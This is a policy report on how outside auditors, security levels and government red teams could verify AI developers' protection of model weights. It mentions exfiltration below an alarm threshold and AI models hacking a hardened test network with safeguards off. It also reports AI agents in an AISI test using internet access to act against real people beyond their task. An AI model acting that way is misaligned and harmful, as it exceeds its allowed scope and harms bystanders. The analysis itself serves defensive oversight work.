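*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which even a careful inspector could misjudge a company's security. The inspector may examine the flagship model and overlook other versions, such as previews for partners, models adjusted for one customer, or weights moved to a data centre that a customer controls. Or the inspector may find that the public service has good logins, usage limits and monitoring, and conclude that the company is secure, even though the systems that store its weights are much more exposed. Outsiders are especially prone to the second mistake because the public service is the part they can test.

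### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep many of these details private. If a thief knows that an egress alarm goes off at one megabyte per second, he can copy a 2-terabyte model at 0.9 megabytes per second in about 26 days without triggering it. If he doesn't know the limit, he has to copy much more slowly or risk being caught. Publishing the limit would help thieves much more than it would reassure honest readers. The same is true of the caveats that Anthropic redacted.

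The law also restricts disclosure. According to Brundage and colleagues, privacy law limits access to some data, trade-secret protection limits what companies can share widely, and export controls may stop them from showing some information to foreign nationals.

The argument that disclosure helps attackers applies to settings, exceptions and known flaws, but it is much weaker for which attackers a company means to stop. A criminal gang could learn from Anthropic's published list that bribing someone with access is a promising approach, but RAND had already published that in 2024.

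Secrecy also leaves companies to assess themselves, and Mitch and colleagues found that this has worked badly elsewhere. For years, the American government mostly relied on health-care organisations to judge whether they were protecting patients' records as required. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures, including many organisations that lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors were also allowed to vouch for themselves until auditors checked a sample in 2019 and found that some had no multifactor authentication, which adds an extra login step. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to have an outside assessment to win a contract.

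Unlike most AI developers, those organisations had a legal duty to meet a written standard. But many of the ones that failed were small firms with few security staff, which isn't true of OpenAI or Google. The comparison is a reason to distrust an unchecked claim of SL3, but it doesn't show how often such claims are wrong.

### How a grade goes out of date

RAND's levels rate a company's defences against an attacker's abilities, so a company's level can fall as attackers improve, even if its own systems stay the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how quickly AI models are getting better at attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models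 had broken into a much better protected network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI spent five months designing and building the test, a network called Zero Energy that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The models started on a connected machine without a login and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find flaws and build their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for the newer model, which may have been its fastest run.

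RAND defines an OC2 attacker as a lone professional with $10,000 and several weeks. At $168 a run, that budget would pay for 59 runs, and even the amateur's $1,000 would pay for five.

That doesn't mean an amateur could now steal OpenAI's weights. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the network had automatic protection but nobody monitoring it. Some of the built-in Windows defences were also off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected machines more easily than AISI had intended. A thief who takes over an administrator's account also still has to move terabytes past whatever limits the company has set. Frontier developers have security teams, and the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable one, said Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helped review the network's design,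 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

But Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Safeguards may not stop criminals for long. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the gap holds, an open-weight model that hacks as well as Astra would appear between January and April 2027. Anyone who downloaded it could train away its safeguards.

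An analyst who graded a company in the spring of 2026 was therefore judging its defences against weaker attackers than it may face a year later. Companies can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws, and Haigh advised organisations to fix them within hours rather than days. A developer that does this may keep its level, but one that still takes weeks is likely to lose it, and the public would not be able to tell them apart.

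### What an auditor would see

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions without the details that would help a thief. The company's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. Several of the authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Brundage's institute, AVERI, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. They also openly acknowledge what the cheaper kinds of audit can't find.

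The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade the audit, not the company. An auditor working at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a company is at SL1. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions are about models' abilities and training runs, so this report applies their levels to weights in the last column of the table.

| Level | Time | Evidence relevant to weights | Claim about weights it could support |
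|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Written statements by the company, some internal documents about one system, interviews with key staff | The company has written rules on access to the weights, and the documents examined don't contradict them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Security documents, records of decisions, past incidents, interviews across several departments | Staff followed the rules in the systems that the auditors sampled |
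| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | The company meets SL3, and the auditors would probably notice if it stopped doing so |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, surprise inspections, laboratory tests of hardware, several independent teams | The same, even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors |

At AAL-1, auditors get most of their evidence by sending questions to the model, whose answers cannot show who can copy its weights. They can notice when a company's policy conflicts with its internal documents, but not when its staff ignore both. They would know more than the safety raters, who depend on what companies publish, but they would still be reading descriptions of security. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and estimate that it would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

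AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors check practice, and they do it by sampling. Suppose a company has 40 storage systems and the auditors pick ten at random. If one of the 40 holds a forgotten copy of the weights, they have a 25 percent chance of finding it. If five systems hold copies, the chance of finding at least one is 78 percent. An AAL-2 audit is much better at detecting widespread carelessness than a single lapse, although one lapse is enough to lose the weights. Good auditors would improve the odds by looking where copies are most likely to be.

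Auditors at AAL-2 would also read about past incidents and talk to staff. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone that the company's own testers had written down a way to copy weights undetected. An auditor would have had a fair chance of finding that document or meeting someone who mentioned it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 audits, which would cost around $1 million or more, as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. In January 2026 they thought these audits could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in methods and in ways to protect secrets. Such an audit could show that a company is below SL3 but not that it has reached SL3, because the auditors would not have seen every route to the weights.

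At AAL-3, auditors may look at anything and must verify all the important parts of a company's security directly. They would still assume that the hardware is sound and that widely used software has no unknown flaws. This does little to weaken a finding about SL3, because criminal gangs rarely get far into the hardware supply chain, but it would seriously weaken a finding about SL5, because corrupting hardware and using unknown flaws are what the strongest states do best. AAL-4 auditors would address part of this problem by taking hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and Brundage and colleagues think governments would probably have to take part. They estimated that both levels would cost several million dollars a year and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, with much uncertainty about both.

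Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They count a company's security posture among the things that change slowly and suggest a deep review once or twice a year. That schedule may suit a company's defenses, but by AISI's figures attackers' capabilities changed a great deal between April and December 2026. An audit of weight security should probably also lapse when a new model makes a class of attacker clearly more capable.

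### Trying to break in

A simulated attack tests the outcome that RAND's definitions describe, while an audit mostly tests whether the controls exist. Developers already use outside or in-house teams to simulate attacks. Mitch and colleagues argue that government teams could add to this work because some of them use classified intelligence about how Chinese and Russian hackers operate, so they can imitate methods that a private firm may never have seen. Government teams also have more time. Private engagements typically last two or three months, Mitch and colleagues found, whereas a team from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once spent eight months on a single federal agency.

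The extra time matters because, on RAND's scale, a crime syndicate has several months and an ordinary state operation has a year. If a private team tries for ten weeks and fails, that is some evidence of SL3 and almost none of SL4. CISA's eight months are closer to what a state would do. A test of SL3 should also include a team that starts with the account and permissions of a researcher who works on the weights, because a test that begins outside the company provides little evidence about protection against insiders.

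A successful break-in is more informative than a failed one, but the public is less likely to hear about it. Government teams give their findings to the organisation they tested. Mitch and colleagues suggest that, if the developer agrees, agencies could share anonymous lessons with other companies. This would help those companies improve, but it wouldn't let outsiders compare developers.

Developers may not want government hackers in their networks. They worry about exposing their research or data they have promised to keep private, and about giving regulators a reason to scrutinize them more closely. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which the attackers and the company's defenders work together openly. These are good for training but a poor measure of whether anyone would notice a real thief, since the defenders know the attack is coming. Government teams are also short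 of staff, and CISA's teams lost people in the cuts of early 2025.

Mitch and colleagues also outlined a law under which companies training the largest models would face regular audits and government break-in tests, with requirements roughly in line with SL3 and SL4. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The regulator would publish a yearly summary of common gaps without naming companies, though it could name those that failed to comply. Outsiders could then learn which companies had broken the rules, but not whether the others had passed easily or barely. The same study describes an industry-run alternative that would list certified companies in a public register, which is more useful to outsiders but depends on companies volunteering.

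### The risk that auditors bring

An auditor with access to a developer's systems is one more person whom a spy can bribe or hack. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) listed the dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, after workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI company staff. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published the paper with support from Google. Besides theft, the dangers include stolen passwords, accidental leaks, and access that someone forgets to revoke when the work ends. Their clearest example is Meta's LLaMA model, whose full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta gave approved outside researchers access in February 2023.

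If auditors are compromised at Dean's rate for insiders, 0.5 percent, a team of ten has roughly a 5 percent chance of including at least one compromised person. Auditors who could copy the weights would add the most risk at the companies that protect them best. Ten more people make almost no difference at a company where 1,000 employees can already copy the weights, but they would nearly double the risk, from 4.9 to 9.5 percent, at a company that has cut access to ten people.

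Someone auditing how a company guards its weights needs network settings, access records, storage inventories and interviews, but doesn't need to read the weights. Testing a model's hidden behaviour, by contrast, may require what Hurel and colleagues call white-box access, which includes the weights. A leak of the audit material would still be serious because, taken together, it would show a thief where to look for the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping such material on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, and letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive parts.

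Official testers can make mistakes too. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AI agents in one of its cyber tests used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. No weights were reported lost, but a developer that wanted to keep outsiders away could cite the incident.

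### Audits promised and required

Developers and governments have announced several kinds of outside checks, but none appears to have produced a public finding on any company's weight security.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who stay for months and talk to staff could reach something like AAL-2, or AAL-3 if they are allowed to examine any system they choose. But Amodei made the proposal as part of a plan for pacing AI development, which suggests the evaluators will mainly study what the models can do. Their work will help prevent weight theft only if its terms cover the company's security, and it will help the public only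 if they can publish what they find.

The companies decide how much access to give and can change their minds. Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not let AISI test their new models, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. OpenAI did give AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out later. These tests measure how well a model attacks other people's networks, so they don't show how well its developer protects its own network.

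The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, Associated Press reported. "Internal controls" could easily include the protection of weights, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could choose a narrow audit and keep the result private. Such an audit would be more useful if it followed the proposals of Brundage and colleagues, which include standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, disclosure of who pays, and a public summary of what the auditor examined and how confident it was.

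Illinois's audits, due from 2028, have the advantage that the state can enforce them. How much they help place a developer on RAND's scale will depend on whether auditors must test security in practice or only compare a company's conduct with its own published framework. OpenAI's framework requires "appropriate" controls without naming an attacker, so a company with such a policy could pass the second kind of audit with only SL2 security.

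The EU's code of practice for AI developers commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" for testing models, as Hurel and colleagues quote it. The code also has separate security requirements, which are close enough to SL3 to give officials a standard to measure companies against. The European Commission's August 2026 requests about security practices could therefore produce the most useful answers, if officials asked how companies meet those requirements. The public probably won't see the answers. If the Commission made its requests under the EU's AI Act, it must keep companies' trade secrets confidential, and a description of how a developer guards its weights would very likely count as one.
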